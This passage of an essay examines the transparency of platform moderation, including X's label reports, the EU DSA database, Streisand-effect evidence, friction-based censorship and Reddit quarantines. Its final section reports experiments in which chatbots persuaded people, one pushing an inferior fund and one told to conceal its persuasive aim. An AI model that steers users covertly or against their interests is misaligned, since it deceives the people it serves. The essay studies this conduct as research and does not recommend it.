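In September X added government-required restrictions to the tool, so users could see whether X had limited their account or posts to comply with local law (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*). If X had withheld a post in a country after a legal demand, the tool would name the country. Authors outside that country would otherwise have been unlikely to notice.

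On 30 October X began to identify individual labelled posts, a feature it said users had often requested. According to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026), X lists the posts with a particular label only if fewer than 5% of the account's posts in that period received it. Roboin Blog's author, who had two labelled posts out of 383, would now see both. With 20 labelled posts, the share would be 5.2%, and X's report would give only the number of labelled posts.

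| Posts in the month | Most posts X will name for one label |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 21 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 383 | 19 |

X names labelled posts only if they make up less than 5% of an account's posts that month, so an account has to post at least 21 times in a month before X will name even one. The tool itself requires only ten posts, so someone who posts between 10 and 20 times a month can learn that X has labelled a post, but not which one. If someone with 20 posts, one of them labelled, had written one more harmless post, X would have named the labelled one.

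X also tells the least to the people whose posts it restricts most often. Someone with four labelled posts out of 100 can reread them and perhaps work out what they have in common, but someone with 40 can't, even though the restriction affects far more of what they write. Because X applies the condition to each label separately, an account with four posts labelled as spam and four as adult content would see all eight, while one with five spam labels would see none.

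X may want to stop spammers from testing which messages its classifier catches. The condition slows this testing, but a patient spammer could send four test messages among 96 harmless posts and read the results a month later. An ordinary user whom the classifier keeps mistaking for a spammer has no reason to plan their posts this way, so they get less information than a spammer who does.

### The EU's database of decisions

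The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they restricted their content, and to send these statements of reasons to a public database. On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, submitted by 367 platforms. That is about 21 million decisions a day. The platforms described 43% of them as fully automated.

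Platforms can select demotion as a restriction when they submit a statement, so the database could supply what most companies leave out of their own reports. But demotion was not among the three most common restrictions listed on its front page, which were disabling access, removal and "other restriction".

Marketplaces dominate the total, so it does not show that social networks rarely demote posts. The most common violations included unsafe or prohibited products and missing or misleading consumer information. A marketplace that finds a dangerous toy takes down the listing, because it has little reason to leave it up and show it to fewer people. Suppose a social network removed 10 million posts in those six months and demoted 30 million. Its 40 million decisions would make up about 1% of the database, so the front page would look the same even though the network demoted three times as many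 posts as it removed.

The front page does not split the figures by platform, so it doesn't show the ratio of removals to demotions on Facebook, TikTok or X. Researchers can download and filter the individual statements, but the results depend on how each company fills in the form. If one company reports a reduced post as demoted and another reports it as "other restriction" with its own description, the second will seem to demote less.

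Early studies found large differences between platforms' reports. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2024), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements from two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and the platforms varied greatly in the restrictions they reported. Automated systems made most decisions, but X reported that it relied only on people. TikTok's users are unlikely to have broken the rules 350 times as often, so much of the gap must come from what each company restricts and what it reports. X's claim also seems inconsistent with its 2026 label reports, where it attributes spam labels to automated systems.

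In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure and that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with X showing the most inconsistencies. Reporting may have improved since, but the database still depends on companies describing their own decisions. If a company's entries include no demotions, the company may have demoted nothing, put its demotions in another category or failed to report them.

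### The reach a post would have had

Even a complete record of demotions would not show how much reach a post lost, which is the figure that matters most to its author. Suppose X hides posts by two authors from people who don't follow them, and each post gets 1,000 views from followers. Without the restriction, one post would have had 100 more views from non-followers, and the other 9,000 more. The first post lost 9% of its reach and the second lost 90%, but Under the Hood would show both authors the same label and the same effect.

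Outsiders have tried to estimate such losses from account owners' statistics. Instagram began to limit recommendations of political content in 2024. Because it shows reach figures only to an account's owner, the campaign group Accountable Tech asked the owners of five accounts with more than 10,000 followers each, including Hillary Clinton, for their figures from March to May. Accountable Tech's *Meta’s Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach* attributes the fall in average reach per post to the limit. But reach also depends on the news and on what an account posts, and a before-and-after comparison of five accounts can't separate these causes from the limit.

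A platform can better estimate how much a label reduces reach by leaving a random sample of the posts it would normally restrict unrestricted, then comparing their reach with that of the rest. Engineers call this a holdback. In the August code, onyxdigital found that X's labels have a field for a holdback experiment, though the code does not show whether X uses it. A holdback would give only the average loss for each label, so authors would not learn the exact loss for a single post. But someone with a spam label could learn whether such labels usually reduce a post's reach by a tenth or by nearly all of it, which none of the four companies discloses.

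## When removal draws attention to what was removed

Deleting a post normally ends its spread, but people can often see that something has gone, and some go looking for it. Occasionally the material then reaches more people than if it had been left alone. This is called the Streisand effect, after a lawsuit the singer Barbra Streisand filed in 2003. If open removal often backfired, platforms would have a strong reason to choose restrictions that nobody notices.

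### The photograph of Streisand's house

Kenneth Adelman, a retired software entrepreneur, photographed the Californian coast from a helicopter and put more than 12,000 pictures online to promote its protection. One showed Streisand's house in Malibu. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Streisand to Pay $177,000 for Photographer’s Legal Fees*, she objected after a visitor to the site added the caption "Streisand Estate, Malibu". The site's owners said in a statement quoted by Boing Boing (2003) that her lawyer sent a letter in February 2003 demanding that the site stop displaying and identifying photographs of the house. They refused. She sued on 20 May, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Streisand sues photographer for posting pictures of Malibu estate* (2003).

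Jansen and Martin (2015) report in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* that people had downloaded the photo six times before Streisand sued, and that two of those downloads were by her own lawyers. They put the number for the following month at over 420,000. Other accounts give that figure as visits to the website, and some visitors may not have downloaded the photo. The increase is enormous either way. In December a judge dismissed the suit, and Streisand later had to pay $177,000 towards Adelman's legal fees.

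Accounts of the case differ in other ways. Jansen and Martin date the lawsuit to February and put the damages at $50 million, while the Los Angeles Times calls it a $10 million suit. Howe argues in *Streisand News Archived*, a page on a fan site, that Streisand only ever wanted her name taken off the picture. Streisand has said so herself, but her lawyer's letter also demanded that the picture no longer be displayed.

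From February to May, Streisand demanded the photo's removal in private, and hardly anyone looked at it. Large numbers of people viewed it only after she went to court, where reporters could read her complaint.

### Sometimes, or on average?

While the case was still going on, Techdirt's *Photo Of Streisand Home Becomes An Internet Hit* concluded that anyone trying to hide something from the internet is "only likely to make it more widely available". Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, coined the term "Streisand effect" two years later.

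The Streisand case is enough to prove that suppression sometimes adds attention. No collection of famous cases can support the stronger claim that suppression adds more attention than it takes away on average, because only failed suppression becomes famous. Jansen and Martin describe this problem as the lack of a control group, and compare it to explaining business success by studying only successful companies.

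Suppose celebrities and companies demand the removal of 10,000 items in a year. In 9,990 cases, the item disappears quietly and loses the 1,000 views it would have had. The other ten demands make the news, and each of those items gains 100,000 views. The public hears only about the ten demands that backfired, but together the 10,000 demands prevented about 10 million views and added 1 million.

A low failure rate does not refute the strong claim either. If each of the ten items had gained 2 million views, the demands would have added 20 million views and prevented 10 million, so suppression would have increased attention on average even though it worked 99.9% of the time. Settling the question requires a sample of attempts chosen without regard to their outcome. Minhui Xue and colleagues came close in 2016 with web pages that Google had delisted. Publishing the addresses again did not raise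 traffic on average, though it did in some cases.

Jansen and Martin also looked for censorship that had not backfired. Activists in Britain published information about Echelon, a surveillance system run by the United States and four allies, in the 1970s and 1980s, and a New Zealand investigator wrote a book about it in 1996. The book reached only a small audience, and most people knew nothing of such programmes until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Soviet censors cut Lenin's supposedly complete works, and this stayed secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Even these examples are biased towards censorship that failed, because someone eventually found out about them, and completely successful censorship leaves no case to study.

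### Why suppression can attract attention

Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to do something because someone has tried to prevent it. The Roman historian Tacitus noticed that when the emperor Nero banned books, readers sought them out eagerly while it was dangerous to own them and lost interest once it was safe. Film promoters have used reactance by asking for a restrictive age rating.

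People may also look for suppressed material because they infer that nobody would bother to suppress something trivial. In 2017, the economists Jeanne Hagenbach and Frédéric Koessler modeled this as a game in which a star knows whether a picture is embarrassing or harmless and decides whether to censor it. The public doesn't know which it is, but sees whether she censors it and then decides whether the picture is worth the effort of finding.

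Bayes' rule gives the strength of the signal. Let q be the probability that the picture is embarrassing, as the public judges it beforehand. Let a be the chance that the star would censor an embarrassing picture, and b the chance that she would censor a harmless one. Once she censors it, the probability becomes:

q′ = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose q is 5%, a is 60% and b is 2%. Then q′ is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.019), or about 61%. If someone would spend up to ten minutes to see an embarrassing picture and no time on a harmless one, the search is worth half a minute to them before the censorship and about six minutes after it, so they would now be willing to do a three-minute search.

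In Hagenbach and Koessler's model, censoring information makes it less available but also prompts more searching. A star who understands this censors only when the first effect outweighs the second, so censorship doesn't backfire on her. It backfires on stars who underestimate how much censoring reveals and therefore censor too often. In this model the Streisand effect results from a mistake, which suggests that experienced censors should cause it less often than celebrities do.

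A censor can avoid sending a signal in two ways. One is to suppress harmful and harmless things alike. In the formula, a then equals b, so q′ equals q and the suppression reveals nothing. A platform that deletes millions of posts a month, many of them by mistake, comes close to this, and a single deletion gives people little reason to think the post was interesting. The other way is to hide the censorship from the public, whose estimate then stays at 5%.

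Outrage can also spread removed material, because people who don't care about the material may share it to punish the censor, especially when the censor looks like a bully. Phillip Bonaffini, an American, sued Bridgeport Hospital, alleging that his wife caught an infection during heart surgery there in 1997 and died. The hospital settled on condition that he not discuss the case. When a newspaper quoted him in 2002, the hospital sued him, but the national coverage was so bad that it soon dropped the suit.

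These mechanisms all require people to know about the suppression, but disrupted habit works even if they don't care about it. Someone who loses access to a website they use every day will look for a way back in, and the tools they use may also give them access to other blocked content.

### Five ways to limit outrage

Jansen and Martin argue that whether censorship backfires depends on a contest between the censor, who tries to keep outrage down, and opponents, who try to raise it. They list five tactics censors use and a way for opponents to counter each one.

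| Censor's tactic | Example | Opponents' counter |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the censorship | Soviet officials secretly censored Lenin's works | Expose it |
| Devalue the target | American officials dismissed reporters who investigated CIA plots against Fidel Castro as a lunatic fringe | Show the target's worth |
| Reinterpret what happened | Streisand's lawsuit presented a picture of the coast as an invasion of privacy | Explain why it is unjust |
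| Use official channels that give an appearance of justice | Complaint procedures that lead nowhere | Seek public support instead |
| Intimidate or reward people | McDonald's offered two activists a settlement if they kept it confidential | Refuse, as they did |

Hiding comes first among the five tactics because, if it works, the censor may not need the other four. The Soviet censors and the agencies behind Echelon relied on secrecy alone for years. The CIA's plots against Castro leaked gradually, and the American authorities needed all five tactics to keep them deniable for 15 years.

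When secrecy fails, it can also draw more attention to what was hidden. In 2009 the trading company Trafigura obtained a court order that stopped The Guardian from reporting a question in the British parliament about toxic waste, and even from mentioning the order. The paper told readers that there was something it was barred from reporting. Twitter users worked out what it was overnight, and Trafigura gave up by midday, after the three-year-old waste story had grown into a much bigger one about press freedom.

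The framework explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. For instance, an appeals process could be a real remedy or an official channel that only soothes people, and the list of tactics gives no way to tell which in advance. Jansen and Martin also chose their cases to illustrate the tactics, so the cases don't show how often each tactic succeeds.

### Blocked websites in China, Pakistan and Turkey

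On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. For a 2018 paper on the consequences, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there needed a VPN, software that connects to the internet through a computer in another country.

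After China blocked Instagram, the average number of people posting in the sample fell from 6,368 a day to 3,376. Instagram lost nearly half its users, so the block did not produce the usual Streisand effect, in which censorship draws more people to what was censored. But the 53% who stayed now had a VPN, which also gave them access to every other blocked site. The day before the block, an app called VPN Express was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China, and a day later it was the sixth. New accounts from the mainland on Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, rose by more than 600%. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose by about 160,000, with increases for pages on the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square.

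Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They attribute the increase in Twitter use to the block rather than the protests because it came on the day of the block, not when the protests began. Twitter use also did not jump in Hong Kong, which had the protests but not the block. Most of the newcomers had no interest in politics. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes.

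Some people who joined Twitter just after the block became interested in politics later. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked when the Twitter users who discussed his death had joined. About three times as many as expected had joined in the week after the block. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold, so these newcomers were on average about half as likely as other users to discuss his death, but there were enough of them to raise the total.

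The researchers estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got round the firewall to keep using Instagram. This estimate is rough because only a few per cent of users tag their location, and those who do may not be typical. The Wikipedia figures also include readers outside China. The direction of the effect is more certain, since downloads, sign-ups and page views all moved at the same time.

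High demand for information can have a similar effect without a new block. According to UCLA Luskin, a school of public affairs, people in China who got around internet restrictions to find news about Covid-19 also gained access to other censored material.

The claim that blocking is useless has weaker support. In *R̶e̶s̶i̶s̶t̶a̶n̶c̶e̶ censorship is futile*, Nabi used old snapshots of traffic rankings from the web analytics company Alexa to conclude that bans had not affected YouTube's rank in Pakistan or Turkey. The Pakistani figures don't support this. YouTube ranked fourth or fifth there from 2009 to 2011, but between ninth and 11th after the government blocked it in September 2012. It clearly kept many users, but a rank can't show how many, since the ninth-ranked site may have far less traffic than the fourth. In Turkey, YouTube ranked fourth both during the block of spring 2014 and just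 after it.

Nabi also used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term. Searches in Pakistan for "Fitna", a controversial film, spiked after the government blocked YouTube over it in 2008. In Turkey, searches for "Haramzadeler", an account that leaked recordings of the prime minister, peaked after the government blocked the audio site SoundCloud in January 2014, although the leaks had begun earlier. But searches might have risen anyway, because news about a scandal drives both searches and censorship, and a government is most likely to block something just as interest in it is growing. For two other bans in Pakistan, Nabi acknowledges that the material appeared too close to the block to tell which caused the interest. The only evidence on actual viewing comes from a single Turkish video.

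### The tweets that Twitter blocked

Platforms face the same difficulty when they act against a post that is already spreading. Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, examined the 1,149 political tweets that Trump posted between 1 November 2020 and 8 January 2021. Twitter put a warning label on 303 of them and left 830 alone. It restricted the other 16 more severely, in most cases by hiding the tweet behind a warning and stopping people from liking, replying to or retweeting it.

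On Twitter, the harsh restriction stopped retweets almost at once, and the company usually applied it within an hour. The labelled tweets, however, spread further and for longer than the tweets without labels. The labels may have attracted attention, or Twitter may have labelled the claims most likely to spread. Sanderson and colleagues cannot rule out either explanation, or the possibility that the tweets would have spread still further without a label.

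The researchers then searched for the same messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. The 16 blocked messages appeared there more often than the others. On Reddit, they appeared in communities with over five times as many subscribers on average. They also got more reactions on Facebook, but the fewest on Instagram.

The 16 blocked tweets had been gaining retweets faster than the others in the first hour, before the block took full effect. That suggests they would have done well everywhere, so their spread on other platforms may not be a Streisand effect, in which people protest against a block by posting the message elsewhere. It would also be unwise to generalise to ordinary users from 16 tweets, all by a sitting president whose every post made the news. The study does establish that a block on one platform leaves copies free to circulate on others.

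### Banned books

Research on American book bans gives a better comparison because it also tracks similar books that nobody banned. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses library lending records to compare the change in loans of banned books with the change for similar titles over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If loans of a banned book rise from 100 to 121 while loans of similar books rise from 100 to 108, the estimated effect of the ban is only the difference between 121 and 108, or about 12%.

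According to George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025), circulation of the 25 most banned titles rose by 12%. An earlier version of the research, described by infoDOCKET (2023), found that banned books also gained more reviews and ratings on Goodreads than other books. More of the reviews mentioned bans, which suggests that news coverage brought in the readers.

A second study, which covered 2,532 bans in the 2021–2022 school year according to beSpacific's *Book bans in political context* (2024), reached a different result. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* reports that the study found little effect on interest in the books at state or national level, judging by Google searches and sales.

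Both results can be right. The 25 most banned titles are the ones that newspapers write about. Most of the other bans hit little-known children's books, and few people outside the district heard about those bans. Robin Stevenson, who has written more than 30 books, told PEN America, which campaigns against book bans, that the bans had significantly hurt sales of her titles on LGBTQ+ subjects and that schools invited her much less often. Her account can't show what is typical, but it fits a pattern in which a few famous titles gain and many obscure ones gain nothing or lose.

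A ban can keep a book off a school district's shelves even if adults elsewhere borrow more copies. Library Journal's *Book Bans in American Libraries* explains that the researchers measured how bans in individual districts affected reading across the country, so a nationwide rise in lending doesn't show that a ban failed locally. Bans may also benefit politicians, and those who gain from the controversy have no reason to avoid a Streisand effect. Republican candidates received 30% more in donations under $500, according to Straight Arrow News' *Banning a book may boost its circulation, small-dollar Republican donations*, which cautions that this analysis is descriptive.

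### Evidence that removal works

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied the consequences in a 2024 paper in Nature, using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. They found that people who had followed the removed accounts shared less misinformation afterwards, and that many other heavy sharers whom Twitter had not removed left the platform.

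The followers shared less after the removals, whereas a backfire on Twitter would have led them to share more. McCabe and colleagues could not say how much of the drop the removals caused, because the riot happened at the same time and could itself have changed what people posted. Data from Twitter also doesn't show what the people who left did elsewhere.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues got round this by measuring attention across the whole internet. They examined 165 bans of 101 well-known influencers. Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the influencers were 63% lower than the researchers estimated they would have been without it, and views of their Wikipedia pages were 43% lower. This is the most direct evidence against the strong claim. The researchers found the bans through Reddit posts, so people had noticed and discussed them, and attention still fell. However, the study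 covers famous people, who had large audiences to lose.

Bans on whole communities have had more mixed results. An earlier study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels, two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became much less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the r/The_Donald members who moved became more hostile in their posts.

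The social network Parler, popular with Trump supporters, went offline in January 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that its users went to similar networks. Their chance of being active on one on a given day rose by 11 percentage points on computers and 16 on phones, and their total activity on such networks did not fall. Parler's users could find much the same thing elsewhere, unlike a banned influencer's followers, who had to find that particular person again.

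People may also not want what a censor withholds until they have had a reason to read it. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers temporarily encouraged students to read such news, the students started reading it and continued after the encouragement ended.

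Instagram's users rushed to VPNs in 2014 because they had lost something they used every day and knew what they were missing. The students, by contrast, had grown up with the block, so it didn't disrupt a habit.

### When backfire is likely

Removal increases the audience only if it brings in more people than it keeps away. Let L be the number of people who would have seen the material but now won't, H the number who hear about the removal, and s the share of those who then find a copy and would not have seen it otherwise. Removal backfires if:

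H × s > L

Suppression is most likely to backfire on material that few people would have seen anyway. The photo Streisand sued over had almost no audience to lose. If removing it would have kept 10 people from seeing it, and one in 100 people who heard about the lawsuit looked at it, the lawsuit backfired once just over 1,000 people had heard about it. Now suppose a platform deletes a video that would have had another million viewers. Even if one in 20 people who hear about the deletion find a copy, more than 20 million people have to hear about it before the deletion increases the video's audience.

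Someone also has to publicise the removal. The banned children's books show that obscurity alone is not enough. A lawsuit publicises a removal automatically, as does a ban on a person with many followers or friends in the press. Most people whose posts a platform deletes have neither, so H may include only the author and a few friends. If a platform restricts a post without anyone finding out, H is zero and the material can't gain an audience from the restriction.

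How many people look for removed material depends on how much they want it and how easily they can get it. Hobbs and Roberts expect censorship to drive people to VPNs when it comes suddenly, when the blocked service has no good substitute and when people are unlikely to be punished for getting round it. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright in 2014, which they suggest may have been an attempt to wean users off it gradually. On social media, people can often find a copy on another platform with a single search, which raises the share who look for it, though having plenty of other things to look at lowers that share.

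The effect of removal on attention can depend on when one measures it. A ban on an influencer might double searches for their name in the first week but still reduce attention to them over the year. News reports of a Streisand effect usually appear in that first week.

A removal can also hurt the censor without adding much to the audience. In 2012 a Scottish council banned a nine-year-old, Martha Payne, from photographing her school lunches for her blog, which had already received 3 million hits in two months. The ban made the council look ridiculous, and it backed down after a government minister called the decision "daft". The inequality includes only viewers, so it leaves out harms such as complaints, bad press and lost users, which may worry a company more than a few thousand extra views.

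## Whether quieter influence meets less resistance

A platform that secretly shows a post to fewer people is unlikely to face an appeal, a protest or a Streisand effect. But evidence that people resist hidden influence less is not evidence that it changes more of what they see or believe, or vice versa. Resisting less here means that people complain, appeal, leave or work around the influence less often.

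Suppose a platform openly restricts one post, which loses 60% of its reach and draws 50 complaints. It secretly restricts another, which loses 5% and draws none. No one could tell from these two cases whether the second restriction led to fewer complaints because it was secret or because it was milder. Much of the real evidence has the same weakness, since quiet measures tend to be both secret and mild.

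### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, one of the two political scientists who studied China's block on Instagram, developed the best-known theory of quiet influence. Roberts's dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), divides online censorship into the three methods named in its title, and the later book *Censored* devotes a chapter to each.

Censorship through fear relies on rules and penalties that people know about. A journalist who expects to go to prison for an article may not write it. Friction makes information harder to reach, for instance through a slow connection or a block that people need a VPN to get round. Flooding buries information under other material. Roberts explains in The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018) that friction and flooding steer people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious.

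Roberts compares this to a tax on information. Suppose 1,000 people would read an article that takes a minute to find, and the government slows the connection so that finding it takes ten. If only 50 of them care enough to wait, the article loses 950 readers without being banned. The 50 most interested people, who would be the most likely to protest, still get to read it.

In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts presents friction and flooding as a way out of the "dictator's dilemma". Heavy repression can backfire and also deprives a government of information about its own people. Under friction and flooding, reports of local corruption still reach the capital, and fewer people are aware of the censorship.

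Roberts also studied people who noticed censorship, by comparing Chinese bloggers who had written nearly identical posts, when censors had deleted one and left the other. Bloggers who lost a post kept writing about the subject and complained about the censorship. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of the book, internet users who notice blatant censorship will try to get round it, as Instagram's users did in 2014. Roberts calls this the "Achilles heel of friction" in Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, because a crisis or a sudden, visible act of censorship can undo the quieter methods.

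This supports the first claim, that people resist more when they notice, but it does not show that friction works because it is hidden. Friction takes effort to overcome and is also easy to miss, and either could explain its success. Someone who knows all about the firewall may still not bother with a VPN, like the Beijing students who never used their free access to the open internet. Separating the effects of effort and secrecy requires a case of friction that everybody knows about.

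### Restrictions that platforms announced

Reddit provided such a case in September 2018, when it announced a measure called quarantine. Anyone who opened a quarantined community saw a warning about highly offensive content and had to choose to continue. Reddit also kept the community's posts out of search results, recommendations and r/all, which lists the site's most popular posts.

Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied two large cases. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist community with more than 250,000 subscribers, on the day it announced the measure, and r/The_Donald, with more than 750,000, in June 2019. The researchers projected each community's earlier trend past its quarantine and compared the projection with the actual figures for the next six months. The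 number of new users was 79.5% below the projection in r/TheRedPill and 58% below it in r/The_Donald. Other communities discussed the quarantines widely, but this did not bring in a wave of newcomers.

These percentages may overstate the effect. The researchers compared each community with 100 similar ones that Reddit had not quarantined, and these also lost newcomers, by an average of 41% in one set and 32% in the other. If the cause was a general decline, the quarantine itself reduced newcomers by about 65% to 70% in r/TheRedPill and 29% to 39% in r/The_Donald. The researchers also suggest another explanation, that the quarantines reduced newcomers to other communities where the same people spent time. Under either explanation the quarantines had an effect, because both quarantined communities lost significantly more newcomers than their comparison groups.

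Existing members noticed and objected. For a while most posts in r/TheRedPill were about the quarantine, as members criticised Reddit's administrators and planned for a possible ban. In November 2019 a moderator of r/The_Donald asked members to bookmark an outside site. Posting fell by 52% in r/TheRedPill but rose by about 4% in r/The_Donald, no more than expected from the comparison communities. The rate of misogynistic or racist language did not change in either.

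Existing members resisted Reddit's open quarantine, but it still kept many others from joining, so friction can evidently work without secrecy. Nobody knows whether secrecy would have made the quarantine more effective, because Reddit did not run a secret one alongside it.

Facebook also announced its penalties for repeatedly sharing falsehoods. At first they applied to pages, groups and websites. *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) extended them to individuals, whose posts would all get less distribution. It introduced a notice to help people decide whether to follow a page that had shared false information.

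*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* (2022) found that engagement per post fell significantly after a group or website had published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false. Engagement only roughly reflects reach, because people can see a post without reacting to it. Thero and Vincent (2020), in *Investigating Facebook's policies to tackle misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that only some repeat offenders had periods when their posts were less popular. Facebook may have applied its announced rule unevenly, or some penalties may have been too mild to detect.

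Emmanuel Vincent, director of the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, told a conference that Rappler covered that the penalties did not change how repeat offenders behaved in the long run. Some people who had shared falsehoods by accident corrected them, but groups and pages that shared them on a massive scale carried on. They could resist the penalty by publishing more, without appealing or leaving.

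| Measure | What the platform disclosed | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's quarantines | The rule, and each case to anyone who visited | Far fewer new users |
| Facebook's penalties for repeated falsehoods | The rule, and a notice about some pages | Less engagement per post, but not for every offender |
| YouTube's 2019 cut in recommendations of borderline videos | The rule, but not which videos it covered | A 70% fall in watch time from such recommendations, by its own count |

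Of the three measures, YouTube's was the most secret and has the second-largest claimed effect, after the quarantine of r/TheRedPill. But these numbers count different things, so they can't be used to rank the measures.

Being open about removal can also reduce later conflict. In a 2019 study of millions of Reddit posts, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that moderators removed fewer later posts by users who had received an explanation for a removal. Moderators did not choose these users at random and may have favoured those who seemed willing to learn. The result still makes sense, because someone who knows which rule they broke can avoid breaking it again. A user whose post is secretly demoted doesn't learn what was wrong with it and may keep posting the same kind of thing.

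### When searchers noticed a biased ranking

Laboratory experiments can keep the material the same and change only its order. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) did this in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, using a mock search engine and 3,600 participants in 39 countries. Participants read short neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, rivals in the 2015 British election, said whom they would vote for, searched for up to 15 minutes and then chose again.

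Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, spread over five screens. One group saw the pages most favourable to Cameron first, another saw those most favourable to Miliband first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate.

The biased rankings raised the number of votes for the favoured candidate by 39.0%. That is a percentage of the candidate's initial votes, so a candidate who began with 50 votes out of 100 would end up with about 70. When participants saw a banner showing which candidate the ranking favoured, the increase was 22.1%. When each result also carried a mark showing whom it favoured, the increase fell to 13.8%. Participants who saw these alerts spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only alternating the results eliminated the effect.

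The researchers assigned the alerts at random, so the difference is good evidence that disclosure weakens this kind of influence. But participants who noticed the bias without an alert moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not notice it. Epstein and Robertson had found the same in 2015, with more than 2,000 Americans. According to *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all*, the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted more on average than the rest.

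*Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all* suggests that people may have too much faith in computers. If they assume that a search engine puts the better candidate first, noticing the order gives them another reason to prefer that candidate. A simpler explanation is that people who read only the top results see the most one-sided selection, so they are more likely both to change their minds and to notice the slant. The researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the slant, so the result does not prove that noticing increased the shift, but it does undermine the assumption that people who notice an influence are safe from it.

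Not every experiment finds that the order of search results matters. Timmermans and colleagues showed people with mild views on five debated topics a balanced set of results, with three levels of bias in the ranking. Attitudes changed by about the same amount at every level. Epstein and colleagues asked people from many countries about two British politicians. Many of these people probably knew little about the politicians, and a ranking can more easily shape opinions that people have not yet formed.

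Shoppers were also hard to influence in this way. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive, without telling most of them that a random fifth of the catalogue was "sponsored". Some used a search engine that secretly moved sponsored books towards the top. Hardly any of these readers could identify the promoted books, and the hidden influence met next to no resistance. But they chose a sponsored book only 22.4% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

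### Influence that people know about

Experiments on nudges suggest that influence can still work when people are told about it. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about medical care at the end of life, with one option already selected. Many kept that option, and telling them about the preselection made little difference. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found in 2018 that a suggested donation to climate protection raised contributions even when participants knew that it might influence them and why.

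People may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they have no strong preference, and telling them about the default changes neither. Participants in Loewenstein's experiment could see the alternative on the same form, but readers can't see the posts that a platform has pushed out of their feeds, so we can't predict from these experiments how readers would respond if they learned that posts' reach had been reduced.

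Chatbots can use arguments, which readers can assess even if they know who is behind them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Only stopping the AI from using evidence and reasoned counterarguments made a clear difference.

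Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found the same in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, even when the advice was bad. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. Presenting it as a bank's chatbot, and disclosing the bank's interest, did not reduce its influence.

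*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that disclosure did reduce a chatbot's influence when it included the chatbot's instructions. The 1,500 British participants each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued in its favour. Without any disclosure, the chatbot increased support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no difference, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

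This is the most direct evidence for the first claim, because all three groups had the same chatbot and only the disclosure differed. Participants who saw the instructions produced more counterarguments, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They were not significantly angrier, so their resistance was mainly based on judgement.

The instructions also told the chatbot to hide its aim. Participants therefore learned that the campaign had intended to deceive as well as persuade them, and may have reacted to that. The people in *Just the Facts* learned only that an AI would try to change their minds. This could explain why disclosure halved the effect in one experiment and made no detectable difference in the other, although the subjects and arguments also differed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure as a whole, so they can't say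 which part mattered.

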